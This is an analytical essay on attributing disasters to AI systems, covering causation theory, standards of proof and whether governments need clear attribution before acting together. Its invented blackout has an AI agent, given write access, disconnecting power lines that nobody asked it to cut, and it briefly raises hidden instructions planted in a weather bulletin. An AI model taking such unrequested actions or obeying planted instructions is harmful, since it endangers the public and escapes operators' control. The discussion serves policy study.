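# Attributing a disaster to an AI system, and whether governments need clear attribution before they act

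## What it means to say that an AI system caused a disaster

Attribution is a finding about what or who caused an event, made with a stated degree of confidence. Courts, coroners, accident investigators and intelligence agencies all make such findings, under different rules. Companies now connect AI systems to software that acts on the world, so an AI agent (a program built on a trained model that can take actions as well as produce text) may send commands to a bank, a laboratory or a power grid. If harm follows, investigators have to work out what part the agent played.

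Many people who study AI governance expect that a warning shot could bring about a coordinated response. A warning shot is an event short of the worst outcome that makes a larger future danger plain to governments and the public. A coordinated response is any action that several governments agree on or take in parallel, from shared suspensions to treaties. The Option Space, a publication on AI and international coordination, opens a study of past warning shots by asking whether a rogue AI system that shut down electrical grids in several countries for a week would be enough to prompt such a response. The study found five conditions favourable to international agreements, including clear attribution, which it defines as "unambiguous evidence of causation". Other writers doubt that governments need clear attribution. Nobody can test either view without first specifying what "an AI caused it"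 means, because the phrase can answer several different questions.

### Five questions

1. Was an AI system involved at all?
2. Would the harm have happened, or been as bad, without it?
3. Which specific system was it? A specific system is an identified model and version, running in an identified deployment, as opposed to "an AI".
4. Did a person intend the harm, make a mistake, or do neither? Misuse is harm that a person intended and used an AI system to bring about. Deployment error is harm that follows from a human mistake in setting up, connecting or supervising a system. An unintended model action is a harmful act that a system took in pursuit of a task and that no person asked for.
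5. Who answers for it? The candidates include the developer, which trained the model, the operator, which was running it when the harm occurred, and any person who misused it.

Investigators can settle any one of these questions without settling the others. Suppose police find, on the laptop of a man who released a poison, long exchanges with a named chatbot about how to make it. They know that an AI system was involved, which one it was, and what the man intended, but not whether he could have made the poison using a library book instead. Or suppose an intruder uses an open-weight model to empty a bank's accounts faster than any human could. The parameters of such a model are public, so anyone can run it without the developer's records or controls. It may be obvious that the theft depended on the model, even if nobody can identify the version or the person who used it. Liability is sometimes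 settled first. Where a statute makes operators pay for harm from their equipment regardless of fault, a court can decide who is liable while engineers still disagree about how the harm happened.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, makes similar distinctions, separating intent, the source of the risk (humans, AI systems or both) and whether one agent or several are involved. Two of Chin's observations suggest that some of the five questions may not have a clear answer. Harm can arise from the interaction of several agents and be impossible to trace to any one of them. Chin also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures in complex, tightly coupled systems can combine into a catastrophe even though each component seems to work as intended. An inquiry into such an event might find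 no malice and no single mistake large enough to explain it.

### But-for causes and contributing causes

The question whether the harm would have happened anyway is the hardest of the five. Lawyers usually approach it through the but-for cause: a factor without which the harm would not have happened. A contributing cause is a looser notion, a factor that made the harm likelier or worse, whether or not it was necessary. (Epidemiologists put a number on "likelier" with the attributable fraction, the share of a risk that would vanish without one factor.)

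The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates aviation, rail and marine accidents, has had to turn these ideas into a working procedure. It avoids the word "cause", mainly because lawyers associate it with blame. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* instead uses "contributing safety factor" for a factor without which the accident would probably not have happened, its consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. This is a but-for test based on probability, so it is stricter than the plain idea of a contributing cause. The ATSB has a separate category for factors that raised the risk but that investigators could not tie to the accident. Its *Investigation report terminology* warns that a factor's place in this category often reflects limited evidence and does not prove that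 the factor played no part.

Taken literally, the but-for test counts too many things as causes. The ATSB gives the example of a train driver who arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves ten minutes late and later hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but being late was not in itself dangerous, and the ATSB would not list it. An AI scheduling tool that delayed the same train would also be a but-for cause of the deaths, but it would be silly to call the crash an AI disaster.

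The test also excludes too many causes, which is a more serious problem. Suppose lightning strikes a tree in a forest and an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the whole forest down. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, M = 1 if the match drops and F = 1 if the forest burns, so that F = max(L, M). Both events occurred, but the forest would still have burned if only one had, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause of the fire.

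The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed a repair. They keep the but-for test but allow the investigator to run it in an altered situation. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- both the event and the outcome happened;
- there is some setting of the other variables under which removing the event removes the outcome, and that setting does not disturb the process by which the event did its work;
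- the event contains no superfluous parts (otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire).

In the forest example, if M (the match) is set to 0, the fire (F) occurs exactly when the lightning (L) does. The lightning is therefore a cause of the fire, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

Halpern (2015) later tightened the rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The investigator may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Since the match did drop, M must stay at 1 or change together with L. The forest survives only if both events are removed, so the cause is the pair, and the lightning and the match are each "part of a cause". Two experts using different versions of the rule could therefore agree on every fact about a fire or a blackout and still disagree on whether to call the AI system a cause of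 it.

There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, describes the Halpern–Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and sets out twelve formal definitions of his own before recommending one. Disaster inquiries are probably affected more by Halpern and Pearl's view that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, and that whoever builds the model decides what to treat as a variable and what to leave in the background. If a model of a forest fire does not include oxygen as a variable, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in that model. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), accept that judgements of actual causation are to that extent subjective. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because it moves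 the dispute to which model represents the world better, but it also lets each interested party argue for the model that suits it.

### How sure is sure enough

A standard of proof is how sure a body must be before it states a finding. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) sets its standard between those used in civil and criminal cases, and Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported the figures that distinguish it from the civil standard. US intelligence agencies instead follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees them.

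| Body | Standard | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Beyond reasonable doubt | No fixed figure |
| Accident investigator (ATSB) | "Probable" | More than 66% |
| Civil court | Balance of probabilities | More than 50% |
| US intelligence agency | No threshold; analysts report a likelihood, often with a confidence level | Anything from 1% to 99% |

The ATSB uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, while American intelligence analysts use it from 55%. A conclusion with a 60% probability would therefore meet the standard of proof in a civil court and count as "likely" in an American intelligence report, but fall below the ATSB's threshold.

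Requiring stronger proof before naming a cause can make an inquiry miss important ones. The ATSB used to list only "significant factors", and its investigators generally demanded near certainty before listing one. They mostly listed the factors closest in time to the crash, such as a technical fault or a pilot's action. They rarely listed weaknesses in how a company trained or supervised its staff, so the reports gave a shallow picture of why crashes happened. An AI inquiry run to the same standard would tend to identify the actions of the employee using the system and miss the developer's role.

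Intelligence agencies state how likely an event is and, separately, how much confidence they have in the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement. *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions* (Scientific American) quotes a definition in which "low confidence" means that the information is of uncertain credibility or plausibility, that it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inference, or that the sources may be unreliable. The term does not mean that a judgement is probably false. In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature, and added that both origins remained plausible (CBS News). Fortune (2025) noted that the finding was not based on new intelligence.

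The agencies have trouble using the scale consistently. A critique by the National Intelligence University (2024), the agencies' own college, found that the directive had never defined the confidence levels, that agencies applied different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". The critique also makes clear that likelihood and confidence are not fully independent, since it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain with low confidence. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, but the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) does so repeatedly. It also records that agencies reached opposite conclusions, largely because they weighed the same reports, and the same gaps, differently. A finding therefore has to specify whom the evidence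 must convince as well as what standard it must meet, because evidence that satisfies one competent body may not satisfy another.

### An invented blackout

In a hypothetical case, a winter storm crosses four countries. One grid company uses an AI agent to forecast demand, and the agent has access to the switching software. Six days earlier, a worker changed the agent's permissions from read-only to write so that it could file its own reports. At 02:14, during the storm, the agent disconnects two cross-border lines. The failure spreads, and the power stays off for a week.

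The agent's involvement is easy to establish. The switching software recorded the commands sent under the agent's credentials. Investigators must rule out an intruder who had stolen those credentials, but if the model provider's records match the software's, they could be almost certain within days that the agent sent the commands.

Establishing whether the agent made the difference takes longer. Engineers rerun the night on a simulator, once without the storm and once without the agent's commands. If the grid survives both runs, the failure required both the storm and the commands, and each is a but-for cause. If the grid fails in both runs, either was enough on its own, as in the forest fire example, and the answer depends on which definition of causation the inquiry adopts. In a third case, the agent disconnects lines that the storm would have cut at 03:00. Halpern's rule allows the inquiry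 to hold fixed the fact that the storm never brought down a working grid. If the agent's commands are then removed, the lights stay on, so under this rule the agent caused the failure and the storm did not.

But the disaster was a week without power, and crews might have restored the grid in a day if the storm had not brought down pylons and blocked the roads. Suppose investigators are 90% confident that the permission change made the commands possible, 80% confident that the commands caused the collapse, and 70% confident that the collapse led to the week-long loss. The ATSB judges each link separately, and since every link exceeds 66%, its report would include both the worker's change and the agent's commands. Inquiries into responsibility generally judge whether each factor led to the final outcome. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7,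 or about 50%, which would be borderline under the civil standard of proof and a "roughly even chance" in an American intelligence report.

It is unclear which version of the AI system was involved. The company's contract names a product, but the vendor was moving its customers from one model version to the next that week, and the agent's requests may have gone to either. Until someone finds out which, grid companies elsewhere cannot tell whether their own agents have the same fault.

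As for intent, the worker wanted to save time, which points to deployment error. Nobody asked the agent to disconnect anything, which points to an unintended model action, and both descriptions can be true. If a hostile group turned out to have hidden instructions in a weather bulletin that the agent read, the case would become misuse. The developer has a strong incentive to treat the agent's conduct as background, like the oxygen in the forest, and the worker's change as the event that needs explaining, while the grid company has an equally strong incentive to do the reverse.

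A court might hold the grid company liable before any of this is resolved, because the company ran the agent and let an employee widen its permissions. A court in another country might hold the developer liable instead. A government couldn't learn from either ruling whether the model is safe to connect to another grid.

### A working definition of "unambiguous"

For the purpose of asking whether governments need clear attribution before they act together, an attribution is unambiguous when it meets three tests.

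- **Questions:** investigators have established that an AI system was involved, that it was at least a contributing cause, which specific system it was, and whether the harm came from misuse, deployment error, an unintended model action or an identified mixture of them. Who answers for it may stay open, since courts take years and national laws differ.
- **Standard:** involvement and identity are at least 90% probable, because both normally leave records. The other two findings are more than 66% probable, the accident investigator's threshold, because they rest on judgements about what would otherwise have happened or what someone meant. None of the four rests on evidence that would earn the label "low confidence".
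- **Audience:** the technical investigators of the governments whose cooperation a response would need, including the government with most to lose from the finding, accept it on evidence that they could inspect for themselves.

These thresholds are a judgement, and reasonable people could set them differently. It matters more who has to accept the finding. If "unambiguous" meant that political leaders had accepted it, the claim that governments act only on unambiguous attribution would be nearly true by definition, since leaders who want to act seldom dispute the grounds for acting. When the test is whether investigators accept the finding, governments could still do nothing after the cause is clear, or act while it is in doubt.

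## The case that governments act together only when the cause is clear

People who hope a disaster might bring governments together tend to want one that AI clearly caused. John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said he hoped for a warning shot within the year, one where "it's undeniable that AI caused it". Many policymakers find the extreme risks of AI abstract, or associate them with science fiction. A real disaster would make those risks concrete, but only for people who believe AI was responsible, rather than a storm or a careless employee.

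This view can mean that clear attribution makes a coordinated response more likely or, more strongly, that governments will not act together without it. Evidence for the weaker claim is much easier to find, and is easy to mistake for evidence for the stronger one.

### Five conditions for an agreement

The study of past warning shots that begins with a week-long blackout is the fullest statement of the view. It asks when such events led to international agreements, as opposed to national laws or voluntary schemes. Its five conditions, which made agreements more likely when they were already in place, were:

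- **Existing institutions:** a body with enough technical expertise and diplomatic standing to convene governments and draft treaties quickly.
- **Clear attribution**, as already defined.
- **Harm across borders:** damage that several countries suffer directly, so that they share an interest in preventing more of it.
- **Political alignment:** incentives strong enough to overcome the usual obstacles to cooperation, such as rivalry between great powers.
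- **Available solutions:** technical or policy measures that governments can adopt at once.

The study's cases are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the thinning of the ozone layer and COVID-19. Its argument about attribution rests mainly on the contrast between Chernobyl and COVID-19. Chernobyl's fallout was traced to a Soviet reactor, and governments agreed on two conventions within five months. After COVID-19, they argued over whether the virus came from nature or a laboratory. The study concludes that this dispute, combined with existing tensions, was a notable barrier to the kind of rapid technical cooperation seen after Chernobyl.

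AI systems, on this account, will usually resemble the second case. If one disrupted financial markets or brought down infrastructure, investigators would have to work out whether the cause was the model's behaviour, the way someone had deployed it, an attacker's use of it, or properties that emerged from the system as a whole. The study describes these as "much murkier chains of causation" than those of nuclear fallout. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because fallout shows where the harm came from but not why the reactor exploded. The equivalent for AI would be proof of which system sent the commands, and that may be fairly easy to get if the operator kept records.

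The study says that the conditions overlap and depend on political circumstances, and offers them as "a rough map of what might matter, not a predictive model". It recommends building institutions and preparing measures before a crisis, and using smaller incidents to practise. It begins by saying that the conditions make agreement more likely. Its conclusion goes further than the cases support, claiming that severe incidents lead to coordinated action "only" when the conditions align.

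### What four cases can establish

If each of the five conditions is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. To isolate the effect of attribution, a researcher would need two disasters that matched on the other four conditions, one with a clear cause and one without. Chernobyl and COVID-19 don't meet this requirement because they also differed in how long the harm lasted, how much economic damage it did, and how willing the main powers were to cooperate.

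The conditions also affect one another. A government on bad terms with its neighbours is less likely to hand over samples or computer logs, or to let foreign experts visit a site. Political rivalry can therefore make the cause unclear and also keep governments from agreeing, in which case establishing the cause might achieve little.

The selection of cases introduces a further bias. The study covers events that were well documented, distinct and often mentioned in discussions of AI governance, and that varied in how much cooperation followed. The variation helps, since a sample of only successes would show nothing. But an event is more likely to become famous if it led to action. Disasters that had an obvious cause, crossed borders and led to no agreement are therefore probably under-represented, and they would be the best evidence of how much a clear cause contributes to cooperation. The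 study lists several events that future work could add, including the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, which would be particularly useful because investigators had to trace harm done through computer networks.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who now rates the cause of an old disaster as "clear" knows what investigators eventually found and whether a treaty followed, which governments at the time did not. A more direct problem for the strong version of the view is that members of the World Health Organization agreed a binding pandemic treaty in 2025 while the origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute. That treaty took more than three years to negotiate and lacks American participation, which is at least compatible with the modest version.

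The historical record is too thin to establish that governments act together only when the cause is clear, so most of the support for this view has to come from an explanation of how ambiguity would hinder joint action. Political scientists have worked on parts of this explanation since the 1980s.

### Windows, focusing events and causal stories

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described policymaking as three largely independent streams: problems that people want dealt with, policies that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds power. Change becomes possible when someone he called a "policy entrepreneur" joins the three during a short "window". A window can open because an indicator such as unemployment changes,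 or because of a "focusing event" such as a crash or a flood.

Kingdon also thought that a focusing event seldom changes policy by itself. It needs what he called accompaniment, usually an existing worry or a proposal already in circulation. An advocate then has to argue that the disaster would not have happened, or would have done less harm, if the proposal had been in force. This is a but-for claim, so the advocate needs attribution to connect the disaster to the proposal. An advocate of licensing for AI models cannot make this claim convincingly about a blackout if nobody knows whether a model caused it.

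Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that catch on and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster*, a 1997 book on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the political scientist Birkland narrowed the term to events that are rare and harmful, affect a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy area, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate that follows. His early theory fits the view that clarity matters. It held that a disaster brought new information about causes and consequences, which ruled out some explanations and made it easier for policymakers to choose a remedy.

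*Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone, 2022), first published in 1989, addresses an earlier step. People put up with many bad conditions because they regard them as fate. Stone argues that a condition becomes a problem for government when someone persuades others that human action caused it and could therefore stop it. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public policy textbook, sets out her four types of explanation. The table applies them to the invented blackout, in which a winter storm struck and an AI agent disconnected two power lines.

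| Type of story | What it asserts | The blackout, told this way |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Nature or luck did it, and nobody is at fault | The storm brought down the grid |
| Intentional | Someone knowingly caused the harm | A hostile group planted instructions for the agent to read |
| Inadvertent | Someone acted deliberately but did not foresee the result | A worker widened the agent's permissions to save time |
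| Mechanical | A thing with no will of its own did what people designed, programmed or trained it to do | The developer trained the agent to act on its forecasts, and it did |

An unintended model action does not fit neatly into any row. People trained the agent, but not to cut those lines. The developer will want to call the event an accident, and its critics will call it carelessness. Stone also warns that explanations with many interacting causes are of little use in politics, because they identify nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious place to intervene. If the study of warning shots is right about how AI systems cause harm, true explanations of AI disasters will often involve many interacting causes.

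Stone's argument requires a story that people accept, but people can accept a story that is unproven or false, so the argument does not quite establish that governments need clear attribution. Clear evidence helps by eliminating rival stories, but other things may also be able to eliminate them.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) abandons part of his early theory, arguing that he had confused greater attention with less ambiguity. His main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. The hijackers used a simple method, carrying weapons through airport screening and forcing their way into unlocked cockpits. Congress addressed screening and cockpit doors, as a narrow response would have, but advocates also attached proposals on bomb detection and checks for airport employees, most of which specialists had been discussing for years. Congress also passed the USA PATRIOT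 Act, a package of criminal justice measures that the political right had long wanted, before the commission of inquiry was created. Birkland adds that a perfectly clear cause might make change harder, because some ambiguity leaves room for compromise, and without it defenders of existing policy may become more resistant.

Someone who thinks clear attribution matters can fairly reply that all of this happened inside one country. A majority in Congress can pass a law that binds everyone, even when the minority disagrees about the cause. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and governments at a negotiation generally cannot outvote one another. An agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without the states that host the leading developers, and after a disaster one of those states may be the one accused. Birkland's examples therefore count against the claim that governments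 need a clear cause before they do anything, but they don't settle whether governments need one before they act together.

There seem to be four ways in which ambiguity could block joint action. Each implies something that an observer could check.

### An undecided remedy

If a worker's change of permissions caused the blackout, the obvious response is a rule about what access operators may give to AI agents. If the model behaved in a way its developer did not expect, governments might suspend that version everywhere and require new tests. If attackers planted the instructions, governments would want security standards and help from foreign police. These measures apply to different parties and burden some countries more than others. Until the cause is known, negotiators who sincerely want to prevent a second blackout may have no specific agreement to sign.

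Some measures make sense whatever the cause of a disaster, such as agreements between governments to notify one another of serious incidents, share technical records or set up a joint inquiry. The conventions on early notification and assistance that followed Chernobyl were of this sort. Uncertainty about the cause should therefore delay some kinds of agreement much more than others.

If this mechanism is real, early agreements will mostly cover notification, assistance and inquiry, and agreements that restrict how companies build or use AI systems will come after investigators have reported. Competing proposals will correspond to competing explanations, and will converge once one explanation is accepted. If governments jointly adopted restrictions aimed at one cause while their own investigators still disagreed about the cause, that would count against the mechanism.

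### Grounds to refuse

An accused government can say that it supports action in principle and is waiting for the facts. This position is easy to take because it sounds responsible and commits the government to nothing. A developer can take the same position at home and press its government to maintain it abroad. When the evidence is overwhelming, refusing to act looks like bad faith, and other governments can more easily justify sanctions or exclusion from a market.

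The accused may also control the evidence. A developer holds the model and the records of its training, and the operator usually holds the logs of what the system did. Either can release this material slowly, or claim that it contains trade secrets or national security information. Such stalling is harder when physical evidence reaches other countries. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. A harmful command sent over a network may leave some traces on the victim's machines, but much of the evidence needed to explain it will be on the sender's.

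A government that would have refused anyway will also cite the lack of proof, but its response once proof arrives can show whether that was its real reason. If ambiguity was the real obstacle, governments that had asked for evidence will move towards agreement after investigators publish a finding that those governments' own experts accept. If they instead drop the complaint about evidence and object on grounds of sovereignty or competitiveness, the ambiguity was a pretext. A demand for more proof that came almost entirely from governments with something to lose would also suggest a pretext.

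### A preferred cause for every faction

Before any disaster, people disagree about what is dangerous in AI. Some worry mainly about criminals and terrorists, some about systems that act against their developers' wishes, some about open-weight models, and some about a rival country. If the cause of a disaster is ambiguous, each group can conclude that it was right and has no reason to change its mind. Negotiators who have not decided on a remedy are still looking for an answer, whereas these groups think they already have one.

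Birkland reports that after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School, Americans blamed the availability of guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and a shortage of money for prevention programmes, among other things. Congress settled on harsher penalties and more funding for school security and violence prevention. Birkland and Regina Lawrence concluded that these were among the few things Congress had the power to do. The policy was narrower than the range of explanations, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to disagreement about causes, because the constitutional limits on Congress and the influence of the gun lobby could also explain it.

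Researchers can test this mechanism by comparing what the same politicians and organisations said about AI before and after an event. If the mechanism operates, their explanations of the event will match the positions they already held, and the explanations in speeches and official statements will become more alike after a credible finding. If Birkland is right about compromise, factions will instead support the same measure while giving incompatible accounts of why it is needed. A treaty whose signatories publicly disagreed about what caused the disaster that prompted it would be strong evidence for Birkland.

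### Findings that come too late

Public attention fades. The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, then gradually realizes what people would have to give up to solve it. Birkland observes that groups that want change therefore have to press their proposals quickly, while groups that prefer things as they are can wait until the pressure to "do something" eases. If the cause is still uncertain, the second group has a respectable reason to wait.

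Suppose, for illustration, that public attention halves every three months after a disaster. About 79% of the original attention would remain if an inquiry reported after one month, but only about 6% if it reported after a year. The accused can exploit this by withholding records for a few months, even if it knows that investigators will eventually get them. On these assumptions, an unambiguous finding could still have little effect if it came late, so the view would also have to require that the cause become clear soon.

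Birkland's research looked for the effects of an event over the following two years, and he notes that some fade very quickly while others last much longer. The commission on the September 11 attacks began work more than a year after them and reported in 2004, after Congress had passed the main laws in response. Legislators evidently did not wait for the official account, but they had little doubt about who had carried out the attacks.

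If delay is what hinders joint action, equally convincing findings will lead to more of it when they come early than when they come late. While the cause remains disputed, proposals will tend to lapse as news coverage declines, without any government having to reject them. An inquiry that reported years after a disaster and still led to an agreement would count against this explanation, unless its report had made the disaster front-page news again.

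## The case that proof is not what decides

All four mechanisms assume that what governments do after a disaster depends on what investigators find. That could be wrong in several ways. Governments might act because people believe AI caused the disaster, whether or not it did. They might fail to act together even when the cause is clear. Or leaders might see the danger in advance and act before any disaster happens.

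### Belief without proof

Voters get angry about a disaster before the accident report is finished. If a blackout lasts a week and most people think an AI agent was responsible, politicians will feel pressure within days, while engineers may need months to confirm or refute the story. Some campaigners for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) therefore treat attribution as a matter of perception. They want people to see AI as the cause and to find it hard to deny that progress in AI was materially involved, but they don't require that AI was actually responsible.

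Perception is one of eight things that these campaigners think an effective warning shot needs:

- the event is likely enough to happen at all;
- it comes early enough for governments to prevent something worse;
- it makes a strong impression on people;
- the harm is sudden, so that people do not gradually get used to it;
- it surprises people enough to make them reconsider what they believed;
- people see AI as the cause;
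- it turns people against further AI development;
- a workable policy is ready, with well-placed advocates.

They think it's quite plausible that no event will meet enough of these criteria to produce an adequate response, and they urge governments not to wait for one.

Perception and proof are more closely linked than this implies, because evidence is usually what makes something hard to deny. For cyberattacks, though, evidence of AI use may soon be easy to get but not very informative. The campaigners consider it practically certain that the next attackers of critical infrastructure will use AI, since suitable tools are already widespread. If every competent attacker uses AI, finding that one of them did so would help little in judging whether the attack would have failed without it.

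Public alarm also depends on how much an event disrupts ordinary life. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and the resulting shortages led to panic buying and a White House response.

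Even a strong public reaction may not lead to restraint. People may blame someone other than AI developers, or they may correctly blame AI and then want more of it.

| Event | Who might get the blame instead | How it could increase the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that someone engineered with AI help | Nature, or a laboratory | Governments use AI to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to fight the outbreak |
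| Police using armed robots against a crowd | The police force and the robots' manufacturer | Armies want machines to take casualties in place of soldiers |
| An AI-assisted attack on a power or fuel network | The hostile state that ordered it | Companies buy AI tools to find and repair weaknesses first |

The robots' designers may have used advanced AI to write the control software or to train the machines in simulation, but a bystander would see only the robots and the police. The campaigners accept that this mistake might not matter if people turned against AI in general. They worry more that people would be angry only at the police and the manufacturer, not at the companies developing the underlying models.

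The last column is a bigger problem for anyone hoping that a disaster will slow AI down, because it doesn't depend on anyone being mistaken. Ukraine's General Staff has credited robotic platforms with reducing casualties by up to 30%. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a hacking operation, and argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. A government could accept every finding of an inquiry into an AI-assisted blackout and still reasonably conclude that its power companies needed better AI.

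### Blaming the machine

Research on blame suggests that people readily hold AI systems responsible, but it is less clear that this helps anyone who wants to regulate the companies behind them. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer. In 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that doctors had approved. They claimed that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision, using the tool only as a guide.

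Social scientists have usually regarded blaming a computer as scapegoating, which protects the people who designed or used it. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, and they warn that treating it as if it were lets companies and officials evade scrutiny. They also point to research showing that people perceive human-like agency in modern AI, which makes it a tempting target. But they think institutions could learn something from the blame, and they distinguish three kinds:

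| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The designers or operators explained too little |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system took over decisions that people should have kept |
| Condemnation | "It should never allow that to happen" | The outcome broke a widely shared moral or safety norm |

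The article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier studies, and it gives no evidence that what people complain about reliably shows what kind of failure occurred. After the invented blackout, customers would probably complain that nobody could explain why the lights went out, whatever the cause. Their complaints might help an inquiry decide what to ask, but they would be a poor substitute for its findings.

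Killoran and Park expect people to blame the machine and overlook the institutions behind it, but the reverse happens in the police example. Both may happen, since an agent that converses and makes plans looks more like a culprit than software hidden inside a robot. In either case, people may not blame a developer's decision to train a more capable model, which a treaty on advanced AI would most likely restrict.

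Relying on public belief is also risky because the belief may be wrong. Suppose the public decides that the model in the blackout had turned against its users, and several governments suspend it. If the blackout actually happened because the worker changed permissions, other grid companies could make the same mistake with a different model. The developer would also have a strong incentive to publish records that contradicted the popular story. People who learned they had been misled might then dismiss the next warning, even if it was accurate.

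Misplaced blame can outlast an inquiry. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* gives the example of Chernobyl, after which people lost trust in nuclear plants in general without recognising how badly the Soviet Union had mishandled that one.

Governments can take drastic action even when an attribution is false or irrelevant. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

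But an invasion needs only a few willing governments. The 2003 invasion of Iraq went ahead although France and Germany opposed it and the UN Security Council never authorised it. A treaty on AI would need more governments, and they would have to keep complying for years. A false belief might therefore be enough to start negotiations but be a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

### Clear causes and weak responses

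Other sceptics doubt that governments would respond well even to a true and undisputed finding. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued along these lines in 2022, using the response to COVID-19. In early 2021, he had advised people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought that a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, should have been easy to achieve. Few researchers did this work, their funding was often public, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He concluded that if governments could not manage the ban, nobody should expect a warning shot to make them deal with the harder problem of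 AI.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a remote chance that research caused COVID-19 should have been enough to justify banning the riskiest experiments. For illustration, a 5% chance and an estimate of 15 to 35 million extra deaths from the pandemic give an expected 750,000 to 1.75 million deaths due to research. The site describes the benefits of such research as negligible so far. Governments weighing expected deaths against benefits in this way would not have needed to settle the origin of the virus before acting.

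Several people replied to Soares that one case proves little, because governments are large and inconsistent and may handle a difficult problem well after failing at an easier one. They cited preparations for the year 2000 computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. They also offered more ordinary explanations for the failures after COVID-19. A proposal for $30 billion of American pandemic funding dropped out of a spending bill, and one person who discussed the episode blamed a lack of grassroots support. Advocates of other reforms commonly expect to spend six to ten years on a major law.

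Soares's defenders answered that AI would require governments to perform better than they ever had, so a few past successes would not be very reassuring. Some of those successes also count for less because, as the researcher Anders Sandberg reportedly said in summarising his own work on the subject, things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons, for instance, had limited military value. Many countries have wanted nuclear weapons and few have built them, but the United States and the Soviet Union had both the motive and the power to discourage others. AI is extremely profitable, and the countries best placed to restrain others are also the ones developing it.

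More fundamentally, COVID-19 is poor evidence that clarity is not enough, because its cause was never clear. People who believe governments need clear attribution would also have predicted a weak response. The pandemic counts against the idea that governments will act on a suspicion, but it cannot show what they would have done with proof. There has also been some response. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there had been little or no global coordination.

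The site's argument about AI companies better supports the claim, or at least better explains how it could be true. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to make a biological weapon, and nobody disputes this. AI companies could say that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, so they must move quickly to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that it wasn't intelligent enough to notice and that the solution is a more intelligent model. People who want to stop the development of superintelligence would draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

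Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why this need not involve bad faith. Let M be the view that the main danger is people misusing AI, S the view that it is AI escaping human control, and E the terrorist attack. Then

P(S | E) / P(M | E) = [P(S) / P(M)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | M)].

If both views made the attack about equally likely, the last ratio is close to 1 and the attack gives nobody a reason to move from one view to the other. Better evidence about the attack cannot change that. An unintended model action that did serious damage could give people a reason to move, because those who think misuse is the only real danger would have considered it unlikely. This is also why the campaigners' list includes surprise.

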